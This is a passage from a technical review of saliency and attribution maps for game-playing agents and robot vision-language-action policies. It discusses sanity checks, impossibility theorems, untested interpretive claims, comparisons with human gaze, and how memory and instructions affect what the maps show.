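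Huber and colleagues ran the model randomisation test on their Atari agents, randomising the weights one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. They used three similarity measures to compare the maps for 1,000 screens from each game. Pairs of random maps averaged below 0.04 on these measures. Maps from occlusion with black squares, RISE and SARFA depended on the weights about as strongly as maps from the best gradient methods in earlier studies. LIME's maps kept similar edges throughout, probably because LIME divides each screen into the same segments regardless of the network's weights.

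The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues did worse. Its maps changed little when random weights replaced those of the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made almost no difference. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's value, instead of adding up the changes for all actions as the original formula does, fixed the problem.

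Passing this test is only weak evidence that a map matches what the policy uses. SARFA with black circles passed it, but its Pac-Man maps still did worse than random ones when the cover was noise.

### When two actions are equally good

Adding up the changes for all actions is especially misleading when the agent has more than one good option. Suppose a delivery robot meets a crate in a corridor and can pass it on either side. It values passing on the left at 9.1, passing on the right at 9.0 and driving straight ahead at 0. The gap on the left is slightly wider, which adds 0.2 to the value of passing on the left.

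If the crate disappears, the value of driving straight rises from 0 to 10, and the values of going left and right stay the same. Half the squared change, the score that Greydanus and colleagues use, is 50. If the two gaps become equally wide, the value of going left falls from 9.1 to 8.9, which gives a score of 0.02. The map therefore shows the crate 2,500 times as strongly as the gap. The crate explains why the robot swerved, but only the wider gap explains why it went left rather than right. A map of the difference between the values of going left and right would give the crate 0 and the gap 0.2.

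Policies that output continuous movements can hide the choice in another way. Some of them, including π0.5, start from random numbers and refine them into a movement, so the same image can lead to a left turn on one run and a right turn on the next. Say the robot avoids the crate by turning 30 degrees left or right, equally often, and turns 35 degrees if the crate is 10 centimetres closer. Moving the crate closer then changes the steering angle by +5 degrees on runs to the left and by -5 degrees on runs to the right. If an engineer averages over many runs to get a steadier map, the average movement is straight into the crate, and the crate gets a score of zero because the two changes cancel.

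If the random numbers alone determine whether the robot goes left or right, no part of the image explains the choice. Running the policy 50 times on one image would show whether its movements fall into two groups. If they do, each group needs its own map. To find out what determines the direction, the engineer can change the scene and count how often the robot goes left.

### Inputs that carry the same information

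Robots often have several inputs that measure nearly the same thing. For the robot arm that Remman and colleagues studied, the joint angles and hand-to-lever distances overlapped in this way. Their two Shapley methods disagreed most clearly while the arm was pulling the lever, when KernelSHAP assigned the two distances more than half of the total credit for three of the four outputs.

KernelSHAP treats the inputs as independent, so it can combine the joint angles of an outstretched arm with the distances of a folded one. The policy's output for this combination is no more meaningful than its output for a grey square. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that filling in missing inputs to match the known ones changes the scores only when the inputs are correlated.

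Causal SHAP needs an order of causes, and that order can be wrong. Remman and colleagues had to put the lever's target angle at the top of the order, although it has no effect on the other inputs. They also had to treat the joint angles as a cause of the gripper's opening, which they admit is not necessarily true. They argue that the method's explanations can agree better with human intuition. Such agreement is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but it does not show which inputs the network uses. A more direct test would be to give the policy a false distance along with the correct joint angles and see whether the arm moves differently. This input is unnatural too, but here the engineer wants to know how the policy reacts to it.

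Retraining can also change which inputs a policy relies on. Two training runs might produce equally good policies for the arm, one relying more on the joint angles and the other more on the distances. Any ranking of the inputs that is the same for both policies must be wrong about one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when equally good models can disagree in this way, no method can rank every input, be faithful to each model and remain stable from one model to the next. This matters less to an engineer with a single finished policy, because a faithful ranking can still exist for that policy. After an update, though, the map may look quite different even if the arm behaves just as before.

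One remedy is to score related inputs together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for scores for whole groups. For the lever arm, a single score could cover all the inputs that describe the hand's position, though it would not help someone who needs to know which sensor to repair.

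### Attention weights

By the middle layers of a VLA policy, the data stored for each image patch already include information from elsewhere in the image, so a high attention weight on a patch showing a cup may bring in information about something other than the cup. Some positions, called attention sinks, also receive a lot of weight whatever they contain.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) compared attention maps from OpenVLA, a VLA policy, with maps from models that handle images and text but do not control robots. In the middle layers of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, attention focused on the object named in the text. OpenVLA's attention was diffuse and often fell on the background or on the wrong objects. Kachaev and colleagues interpret this as a sign that OpenVLA lost the connection between words and images during training on robot actions.

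The paper also reports a simulated test, which is better evidence of this loss than the maps are. The robot had to put a carrot on the board that showed a named colour, shape, traffic sign or other symbol. OpenVLA did much worse than the model it was built from in nearly every category, but matched it on colours. This suggests a way to check the maps. If diffuse attention indicates a lost connection, attention should stay focused when the instruction names a colour. The comparison with Qwen2.5-VL is not ideal, because OpenVLA was built from a different model, PrismaticVLM.

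*VLA-Trace* reports an apparently opposite trend, in which fine-tuning moves attention away from the background and towards the robot and the objects it handles. The two results need not conflict, because *VLA-Trace* maps attention from the action to the image before and after fine-tuning, while Kachaev and colleagues look at how well attention locates the object named in the text. But a reader who saw only one set of maps could easily draw the wrong general conclusion about what training does to a policy.

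*VLA-Trace* scores its maps by taking the 10% of patches with the most attention and measuring how much they overlap with the target object in the simulator. A high overlap shows that attention is where a person would expect, so this score again measures plausibility. The paper also tests influence by blocking attention and measuring how often the policies still complete their tasks. It cuts the links between image and words in π0.5 and removes OpenVLA's access to the image. Because the test blocks the links in all layers at once, it can show that a policy needs the connection, but not that the brightest patch on a map matters more than the others.

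Grant and colleagues intervened more precisely by taking internal activations from π0.5 during one task and injecting them into the part of the network that generates movements while the policy was processing the scene for another task. The policy reproduced the movements of the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a physical arm, injection made the robot switch to the injected task in all 26 runs in one orientation and in 18 of 26 in another. The robot never switched without the injection or when the researchers injected a random direction, so a disturbance alone does not explain the effect. During such a run, an attention map of the scene in front of the robot might look sensible but have little to do with where the arm goes.

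### The impossibility theorems

Suppose a robot's speed depends only on its distance from a person. It drives at 0.5 m/s when the person is 1 metre away and at 1 m/s when the person is at the baseline distance of 6 metres. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the distance a score of 0.5 - 1 = -0.5. Two robots can both fit this description even if one slows down and the other speeds up when the person comes 10 centimetres closer. They get the same score because it depends only on the speeds at 1 metre and 6 metres, so the person can't use it to predict how either robot will respond if they step closer.

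Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this happens far more generally. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the current output and the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

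The theorem also has two conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of a reasonable size usually are.

Take any rule that uses only the map to decide whether a robot speeds up or slows down as the person approaches. Its sensitivity is how reliably it recognises robots that speed up, and its specificity is how reliably it recognises those that slow down, each measured on the hardest case. Under these conditions,

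$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing by coin flip identifies each kind correctly half the time, and so does as well as this limit allows. The proof works like the example. Whatever a model does near the current input, its behaviour further away can be adjusted to produce any score.

This result does not apply to gradients if the change in question is small enough, since a gradient describes precisely how the output changes close to the current input. Gradients can still fail for larger changes.

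Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets, since a worst-case theorem might matter little if such networks were never the hard cases. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data such as credit applications, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. But the image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, and few people looking at a heat map want to know what would happen if one pixel changed.

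None of these networks controlled a robot, but the theorem's conditions fit robot policies well, since these are usually large networks with continuous inputs. A SHAP chart alone therefore cannot guarantee that the arm would reach further if the lever were further away, or that it ignores an input with a score of zero, though either conclusion may be true. The theorem does not affect questions about the baseline itself. In the example, -0.5 correctly gives the difference in speed between having the person at 1 metre and at 6 metres. The theorem does not cover attention maps or most masking scores, because they are not complete, but this does not make them reliable.

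### Testing one question at a time

Bilodeau and colleagues do not conclude that people should give up on understanding models. They recommend choosing a specific question and running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. Suppose the question is whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when one input moves by up to $\delta$, and the output can never change faster than $L$ times the input. With $n$ randomly chosen changes, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

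$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs of the model detect the effect 92% of the time. If ten inputs can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to pass 90%. Testing the position of one cup this way is therefore easy, but testing every pixel of a camera image is infeasible. The limit on how fast the output changes also may not hold for a robot. A gripper command can flip from open to closed at a threshold, so random testing could miss a narrow range of positions in which the gripper opens.

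Maps can still be informative if the method suits the question. Huber and colleagues suggest that SARFA with black masks is suitable for finding out which objects in Pac-Man affected the choice of action by being present. Most of the other methods they tried also highlighted the score display, which helps the agent judge how well the game is going but is not needed for choosing a move.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add further checks on their maps. They total the scores for each object on a fixed set of inputs throughout training, so any change must come from the network's weights. They also repeat their main results with other attribution methods and compare the maps with the agent's behaviour. In Breakout, for example, they change the colours of the bricks and the score display to see whether agents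 with different maps also differ in how well they cope. They also study a simulated human body with muscles, which receives both vision and signals about its own posture, and find that it has come to rely too heavily on redundant senses. Agreement between methods is weaker support than the tests of behaviour, because several methods could all tend to highlight conspicuous objects.

For the arm and the two cups, an engineer could use a map to decide which objects to move first. It would be sensible to also move a few that the map left blank. If the arm reacts to those just as often, the map does not help the engineer choose what to test.

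## Why a highlighted region does not say what the agent made of it

A faithful map shows which parts of the image affected the action and by how much. The reader has to work out what the policy recognised there, how it related that thing to the rest of the scene, and whether that thing made the robot approach or keep away.

Take a robot hand that slides along the edge of a table with one cup on it. The hand is at position $h$ and the cup at position $c$, both in metres from the left end, and the policy outputs a velocity $v$. Here are three policies that use the cup differently:

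| Role of the cup | Velocity $v$ | What the hand does | Size of the cup's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $c - h$ | Moves to the cup | 1 |
| Obstacle | $h - c$ | Moves away from the cup | 1 |
| Landmark | $c - 0.2 - h$ | Stops 20 cm to the left of the cup | 1 |

All three produce the same heat map, and the map is faithful each time. Showing the sign of the gradient would distinguish the obstacle, which scores -1, but the target and the landmark would still look alike.

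The hand's position also scores 1 in every row. A reader who sees both the hand and the cup highlighted may guess that the policy uses the distance between them. That is correct here, but the map would highlight the same two places if the policy used the sum of their positions. Beylier and colleagues, who add up the scores for each object, acknowledge that this can obscure relations such as distances and velocities.

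### What researchers have read into maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers had filled these gaps for game-playing agents. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour based on saliency maps, in 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers assumed that the agent was focusing on the highlighted area. In 40 (87%), they also proposed what the agent had learned. They gave further experimental evidence for only three (7%).

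Some of the claims are imaginative. When an agent playing the racing game Enduro had only 13 cars left to pass, the highlights moved from the other cars to the mileage board, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another claim is that an agent playing Seaquest notices a diver, mistakes it for an enemy and shoots at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could show this claim to be false. A testable version might be that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies.

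Testing a claim may require only a small change to the game, as it did for one of the three claims tested. The maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so the researchers added a pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent kept to its route and left the pellet uneaten.

The survey is small, and a single paper supplied 17 of its 46 claims. None of those 17 was tested, but leaving them out would raise the tested share only to 10%. The survey covers work only up to 2019, but Beylier and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers still typically draw maps for a few frames from a trained agent and interpret its strategy by eye.

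### Writing a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend putting such claims into a standard form:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

A concept is "salient" here if it scores highly on the map. For the arm that reached for the wrong cup, an engineer might infer from the left cup's salience that the policy has learned to recognise the user's cup and so reaches for it wherever it stands. Swapping the two cups would test this.

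The swap works because it changes the scene without changing who owns which cup. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change, which they call interventions. The cup examples are this report's own.

| Intervention | What it changes | Example from games | Example with cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Adding noise to the image | Putting a grey square over a cup in the image |
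| Semantics-preserving | The pixels and the state of the game, but not the concept in question | Mirroring the screen across a line of symmetry | Swapping the two cups |
| Fat-hand | The pixels, the state and, unintentionally, the concept in question | Moving the agent to a new position | Taking one cup away, which also removes the choice between them |

Most attribution methods distort the image, so their scores measure how the network responds to altered pixels. Readers, however, use the maps to make claims about objects, such as cups or enemies. Atrey and colleagues test such claims by changing the game itself.

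### Three claims put to the test

They did this in Breakout and Amidar, using Toybox, a re-creation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game's state directly. They drew gradient, blur and object maps for agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers, and many people believe that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The map of one frame was bright around the tunnel, which seemed to support this. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. They also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, in case the tunnel's distance from them was responsible, but the original pattern did not return. They conclude that the salience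 depended heavily on location, so it was not evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels.

This is a good argument against inferring the aim from the map, but it does not show that the agent doesn't aim. Suppose one output decides where the ball goes. The agent steers the ball towards the tunnel when the output is positive and away from it when the output is negative. Blurring out the tunnel changes the output to 0, and the salience score is half the square of that change. If the output is 4 for a tunnel on the right and 1 for a tunnel on the left, the scores are 8 and 0.5. The salience differs by a factor of 16, yet the agent aims at the tunnel both times. If the output for the left tunnel were -4, the score would be 8 again, although the agent would be steering away.

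Steady salience is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour. Atrey and colleagues measured how salient the moved tunnel was, but they did not measure where the agent then sent the ball. Counting how often the agent sends the ball through the moved tunnel would test the behaviour more directly.

The shift does show that the network responds differently to tunnels in different places. Breakout is deterministic, so an agent may have seen tunnels in only a few positions during training. It could have learned to aim at those without learning anything about tunnels in general. The claim would then hold for the original frame but not for the game as a whole, an important difference for a robot whose surroundings are about to change.

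The second test did measure behaviour. Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own figure. This suggested that the agent used the score as a guide for moving around the maze. Atrey and colleagues tampered with the display in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
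- starting it at 3,000 and making it count down.

The agent did worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early, but the display's salience changed over time in nearly the same way as in the original game. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even at the highest correlation, salience accounted for less than 8% of the variation in reward. The paper calls all but one of the correlations insignificant, although its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. With about 1,000 time steps, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant, so its size is more informative than its p-value.

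The maps correctly showed that the display mattered to this agent, but they did not show what the agent used it for, because the display was about as salient when the number was nonsense as when it was correct.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. Atrey and colleagues measured the distances over 1,000 frames. In object maps, the relationship between distance and salience had no consistent direction across the five enemies. In blur maps, nearer enemies were slightly more salient, with correlations between -0.19 and -0.32.

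They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. For object maps, all five correlations were between -0.07 and 0.04. For blur maps, only one of the five was still statistically significant, at -0.13. The weak link in the original frames may have come from something that tends to accompany closeness, such as the part of the maze where player and enemy meet. The result shows how easily people watching a game can see a pattern that largely disappears when measured, but, as with the tunnel, it does not show that the agent failed to avoid enemies.

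### Using a map to choose an experiment

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory. An engineer can use a map to decide what to change next, such as a score display that few people would otherwise have thought to alter. If the attribution scores are faithful, the engineer can also report that the display affected the agent's output. But the engineer can't claim that the agent uses the displayed score to find its way until someone changes that score and watches how the agent's route changes.

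More recent experiments by Beylier and colleagues show that this can work well. In their Breakout maps, the bricks received about 60% of the total attribution score for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any group.

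A modified version of Pong had a second ball that earned no reward. The agents' maps still gave this ball some weight. When an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it usually went for the one with the higher score, but sometimes went for the one that earned no reward. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences, so colour alone did not explain them.

The maps pointed to differences in behaviour here, which is a reason not to dismiss them entirely. But the recolouring shows only that some agents depended on the bricks' appearance. Those agents might have used the bricks to find tunnels, to track how far the game had progressed, or for something people have no name for.

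### Why some maps look convincing

A map can also persuade people for reasons that have nothing to do with the policy. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people interpret a map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn themselves. In slightly simplified form, the theory is

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\; e^{-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}(e,\, e_c))}$$

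Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability a person gave to output $c$ for image $x$ before seeing the map $e$, and $e_c$ is the map they would draw to justify $c$. The function "sim" measures how similar $e$ and $e_c$ are, and $\lambda$ sets how much a mismatch counts.

Suppose an engineer thinks a robot arm is equally likely to be reaching for a mug or a bottle. The attribution map has a similarity of 0.9 to the map the engineer would draw for the mug and 0.4 to the one for the bottle. With $\lambda = 3$, the engineer becomes 82% confident that the arm is reaching for the mug. This calculation doesn't depend on how the policy works. If the arm were using the mug as a landmark to find the bottle, it could produce the same map, and the engineer would still be 82% confident in the wrong answer.

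Yang and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier, not on an agent. Participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given to each of 89 pictures; 46 participants saw maps and 41 did not. Other participants marked the regions they thought were important for each label. The theory's predicted accuracy for each picture had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' actual accuracy. Without a map, people expected the classifier to choose the true label 73% of the time. Maps helped on average when the classifier was wrong, but they lowered accuracy on 33 of the 89 pictures. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) had already found that maps helped people when a classifier was wrong and hurt when it was right. It suggests that the maps led people to consider that the classifier might be mistaken, which is useful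 but different from understanding the mistake.

Researchers can also make maps more plausible on purpose. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, recorded where people looked while classifying pictures or searching for vehicles in driving scenes, and then tuned maps of vision models to resemble those records. The tuned maps were more plausible but less faithful for image classifiers, and better in both respects for models that locate objects. Before tuning, the gradient maps of the object-locating models were generally less faithful than maps of where people looked. Human attention can therefore sometimes be a good guide to what a model uses, but finding out when requires a separate test of faithfulness.

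Researchers still cite plausibility as a reason to favour new methods. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) recommends its maps partly because they align more closely with human interpretations, though it also evaluates their faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* says that whoever provides an explanation has an incentive to make it plausible, and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

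### Comparing agents' maps with human gaze

Measuring where people look at least gives researchers a number for how well a map matches human gaze, instead of a vague sense that it looks right. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this for six Atari games in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They used eye-tracking records from *Atari-HEAD* (2019), where people played almost frame by frame and so had time to look around. Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict human gaze and compared its predictions with blur maps of the agents. The network let them include screens that only the agents had reached.

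The average correlation between the two rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. During training, it closely followed the agents' game scores, with an average correlation of 0.813. But training can improve an agent's play and make its maps more human-like without either change causing the other, so these figures don't show that the agents played better because they had learned to look in the right places. More than half of the final agreement was also already present before training. Guo and colleagues note that untrained networks already respond to conspicuous features of the screen, which can attract people's eyes too.

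An agent's map could also match human gaze well just before the agent made a bad move. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the agents lost a life. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the agents' maps matched human gaze better in these frames than in ordinary ones. In one frame, the map highlighted Ms. Pac-Man and a ghost, much as the gaze model did, and the agent then ran into the ghost. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps matched human gaze less well before failures. Guo and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a bad decision despite good perception and the second as a failure of perception. They caution that such interpretations are hypotheses that need to be tested by changing the game.

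A mismatch between an agent's attribution map and where people look is weak evidence of a fault, because people use information they are not looking at. When Guo and colleagues trained Breakout agents to value distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, the maps highlighted the number of lives left. People rarely look at that number, but they can remember it.

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to infer what information players use from their moves instead of their gaze. One network hid most of the screen's features while another predicted the player's next move from the rest, so the first learned to keep the features most useful for prediction. With 16% of the features visible, these masks predicted people's moves better than masks based on recent gaze. This is partly because only the learned masks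 were optimised for prediction, but it still suggests that gaze is an incomplete record even of a person's own decisions. Masks learned from people also matched gaze better than masks learned from agents did, with average scores of 3.26 and 2.49, where random attention would score 1.

An agent that chooses where to look can still make poor use of what it finds. *CR-Eyes* (2026) describes one such Atari agent, which picks out its own avatar as relevant but fails to use this to play effectively.

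For a robot arm, comparing the map with a person's gaze would leave the same ambiguity. A person reaching around one cup to pick up another will probably look at both, the first to avoid it and the second to grasp it. A map that matched this person's gaze perfectly would still not show which cup the arm was going to pick up.

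## Decisions that depend on history, instructions and feedback

A map of the current camera image can only score what is in that image. A robot's movement may also depend on something it saw a minute ago, on how far it has got through its instructions, or on a plan it made from an earlier image. Many policies compute

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, h_t, \ell)$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation, $h_t$ is a memory of earlier ones and $\ell$ is the instruction. A map of $o_t$ treats $h_t$ and $\ell$ as fixed, so it leaves them out even when they determined the movement. Feedback causes a different problem, because a change too small to matter now can decide what the robot sees later.

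### Evidence held in memory

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) studies a VLA policy that controls a simulated arm. The arm has to move a cube to a target a set number of times, from one to five, and then press a button. The scene looks much the same before the second pick as before the third, so the policy needs memory to stop at the right time. An attribution map of the image just before the press might highlight the button, but it would not show how the policy kept count.

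The policy relied on elapsed time. Its memory holds 32 frames spread evenly over the episode, each stamped with its time step. When Zhang and An made the arm stand still twice for five seconds, success fell from 47 to 16 of 50 episodes, and nearly all the failures were early presses. Success recovered when they kept the paused frames out of the memory. Even without pauses, running the time stamps 1.5 times as fast caused early presses, and running them at half speed caused extra repetitions.

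Scoring all 32 frames might not have revealed this reliance on elapsed time, because elapsed time is not a region of any image. Relying on time can also be correct. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) tests a real robot on steeping tea, where the right action depends on how long ago something happened.

Gradient maps can be extended to past frames. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, did this for game-playing agents by passing the gradient back through the memory. The score of an earlier frame $o_t$ for the decision at time $n$ is

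$$\sum_{a} \left\| \frac{\partial Q(\hat s_n, a)}{\partial \hat s_n}\, \frac{\partial \hat s_n}{\partial o_t} \right\|^2$$

where $\hat s_n$ is the memory's summary of the episode so far. They tested this on versions of the games in which the current screen contains everything the agent needs. Frames from the first two-thirds of an episode still had a considerable effect on the Q-values, with every type of memory they tried.

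When Wang and colleagues added noise to a single past frame, or shuffled the first few frames, the agents' later choices changed. This shows that the agents were sensitive to old frames that had no bearing on the game. A reader might mistake a map that highlights these frames for noise, and will find no sensible reason for the highlights.

Greydanus and colleagues tried a simpler test on their Atari agents. They reduced the values in the agent's memory by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball hit the paddle, but they cautioned that any disturbance might have its largest effect at that moment. Even if the memory does matter most then, the test doesn't show what information it holds.

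### The stage of an instruction

Suppose a robot is told to "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television". When it stops, the television may be visible only in a recent image, while older images show the pool table, which no longer matters. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* found that maps from existing methods barely change as a robot moves from one part of its directions to the next, and calls this instruction-stage insensitivity. With one of these methods, TAM, maps from different stages had an average similarity of 96.8%.

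The paper's own method works out which part of the instruction each image relates to:

1. For every image the policy uses, past or current, multiply the attention between each word and each image patch by the gradient of the chosen action's score with respect to that attention. Keep only the positive results.
2. Add up the results for each word, and scale them so that the words' shares $p_t(i)$ sum to 1.
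3. Compute the average position of the important words in an instruction of $L$ words. This is the image's stage, from 0 for the first word to 1 for the last:

$$\mu_t = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{i-1}{L-1}\, p_t(i)$$

4. Weight each past image by how close its stage is to that of the current image, $\mu_T$:

$$\gamma_t \propto e^{-|\mu_T - \mu_t|/0.25}$$

5. Average the past images' word shares using these weights, and use the result to adjust the current map.
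6. Filter out isolated patches unless they have a strong link to a particular word.

If the current image is at stage 0.8 and two past images are at 0.7 and 0.2, the past images get weights of 88% and 12%. The average can mislead because an image whose scores are split evenly between the first and last words gets a stage of 0.5, as if it belonged to the middle of the route.

The paper measures faithfulness by masking the highlighted regions, recording how much less likely the chosen action becomes, and subtracting the average effect of random masks. It measures plausibility by how well the highlights overlap with objects relevant to the instruction. The table gives results for the policy NaVILA on two sets of simulated routes, R2R and RxR. DEX-AR and TAM are methods designed for models that generate text about images.

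| Method | Faithfulness, R2R | Faithfulness, RxR | Overlap, R2R | Overlap, RxR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 14.5 | 21.1 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| TAM | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.7 | 27.8 | 35.9 | 28.6 |
| Stage-aware method | 32.0 | 28.5 | 43.7 | 42.4 |

Compared with Grad-CAM, the gain in faithfulness is large on R2R but tiny on RxR. Using past images also contributes little to the gain. Removing step 5 lowers the R2R score by only 1.2 points, while removing the filter lowers it by 4.2. Step 5 can't change the map very much because it multiplies each word's scores by a number between 0.7 and 1. Without either step, the method still scores 26.6, well above Grad-CAM.

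The new maps change more between stages, with an average similarity of 57.4%. That is an improvement only if the policy's use of the images changes too. In one failure the paper analyses, the robot should have turned right at the living room but went straight, and the scores stayed on "kitchen" from the previous clause. If the policy was still following that clause, a faithful map should also have stayed the same. An engineer could check this by deleting the kitchen clause and seeing whether the robot then turns right.

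The researchers also ran the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and show the method's maps beside DEX-AR's for two routes. The new maps follow the directions more closely, but this was judged by eye. The test shows that the method can produce plausible maps on a real robot. The evidence that the maps are faithful still comes from simulation.

### Whether vision or language governs the action

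An engineer may first want to know whether the instruction affects the robot's decisions at all. Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023), in *MAEA*, made an early attempt to estimate how much vision, language and the agent's previous action each contributed to the decisions of four policies for simulated household tasks. At the layer where each network combines its inputs, they multiplied the features by their gradients and converted the total for each input into a percentage. One policy, ET, relied heavily on vision, while another, MOCA, slightly favoured language.

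They also tracked the average position of the important words, much as the stage-aware method does. For MOCA, this position moved steadily through the instruction as the episode went on, but for ET and a baseline policy it did not. All these scores come from expert demonstrations, because the policies often got stuck, for example facing a wall. The scores therefore describe how a policy responds along an expert's route, which it might not have been able to follow on its own.

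A percentage also doesn't show what the robot would do without the input. Grant and colleagues tested this on newer VLA policies by leaving the instruction empty. The table shows how often the policies completed the task in simulation.

| Policy | Tasks | Correct instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO object | 100% | 96% |
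| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO goal | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | LIBERO object | 93% | 70% |
| GR00T N1.5 | LIBERO goal | 97% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO object | 89.2% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | MetaWorld, easy | 85% | 82% |

The scene strongly suggests what to do in the object tasks but is ambiguous in the goal tasks. Grant and colleagues conclude that language becomes necessary when the visual input doesn't make the goal clear. SmolVLA's complete failure on the object tasks doesn't fit this conclusion neatly. It also failed with one-word and irrelevant instructions, so the unfamiliar input may have disrupted the policy, much as a grey square in an image can.

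Even when an instruction affects what the policy does, the policy may not follow its meaning. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials. An attribution map over the words could correctly give the object's name a high score, and a reader might then assume that the policy had understood the whole sentence.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) compares the movements a policy predicts with and without the instruction, then amplifies the difference to make the robot follow the instruction more closely. This difference could also measure how much the instruction influences the policy at a single moment.

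Grant and colleagues copied internal activations from one task into another, showing what can happen after the policy has picked a goal. In tests on a physical arm running π0.5, they moved an object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been when they recorded the activations. When they injected those activations, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing on air. Without injection, it went to the object's new position. Vision therefore normally guided this arm, but the part of the network that generates movements followed stored coordinates when it received them.

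The effect varied between policies. In simulation, the injected task prevailed in at least 96% of the comparisons for π0.5, X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, but in only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. These figures leave out near ties, which made up 60% of the steps for X-VLA.

A highlighted cup is therefore ambiguous in another way, because the policy may be locating the cup or may be recognising a familiar scene and heading for where the cup stood in training. Moving the cup a few centimetres would help distinguish the two.

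### Movements planned from an earlier image

VLA policies usually plan a chunk of several movements from one image. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested how this affects a real arm picking a red cube off a conveyor belt. If the arm makes 20 movements a second and carries out 15 before using a new plan, it starts the last one at least 0.7 seconds after the camera took the image. On the fastest belt, at 5 cm/s, the cube has moved at least 3.5 cm by then.

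Li and colleagues shortened this delay by raising the rate from 20 to 30 movements a second, so that the arm finished each chunk sooner. Their best method's success rate on the fast belt rose from 13% to 93%, though they ran only 15 trials at each rate.

*πR²* (2026) points out that a robot carrying out a fixed chunk of movements cannot react to an image that arrives partway through. An engineer can still run the policy on that image and draw a map, but the map would explain a decision the robot never made. The map needs to use the image from which the policy planned the chunk, and its label should give that image's age.

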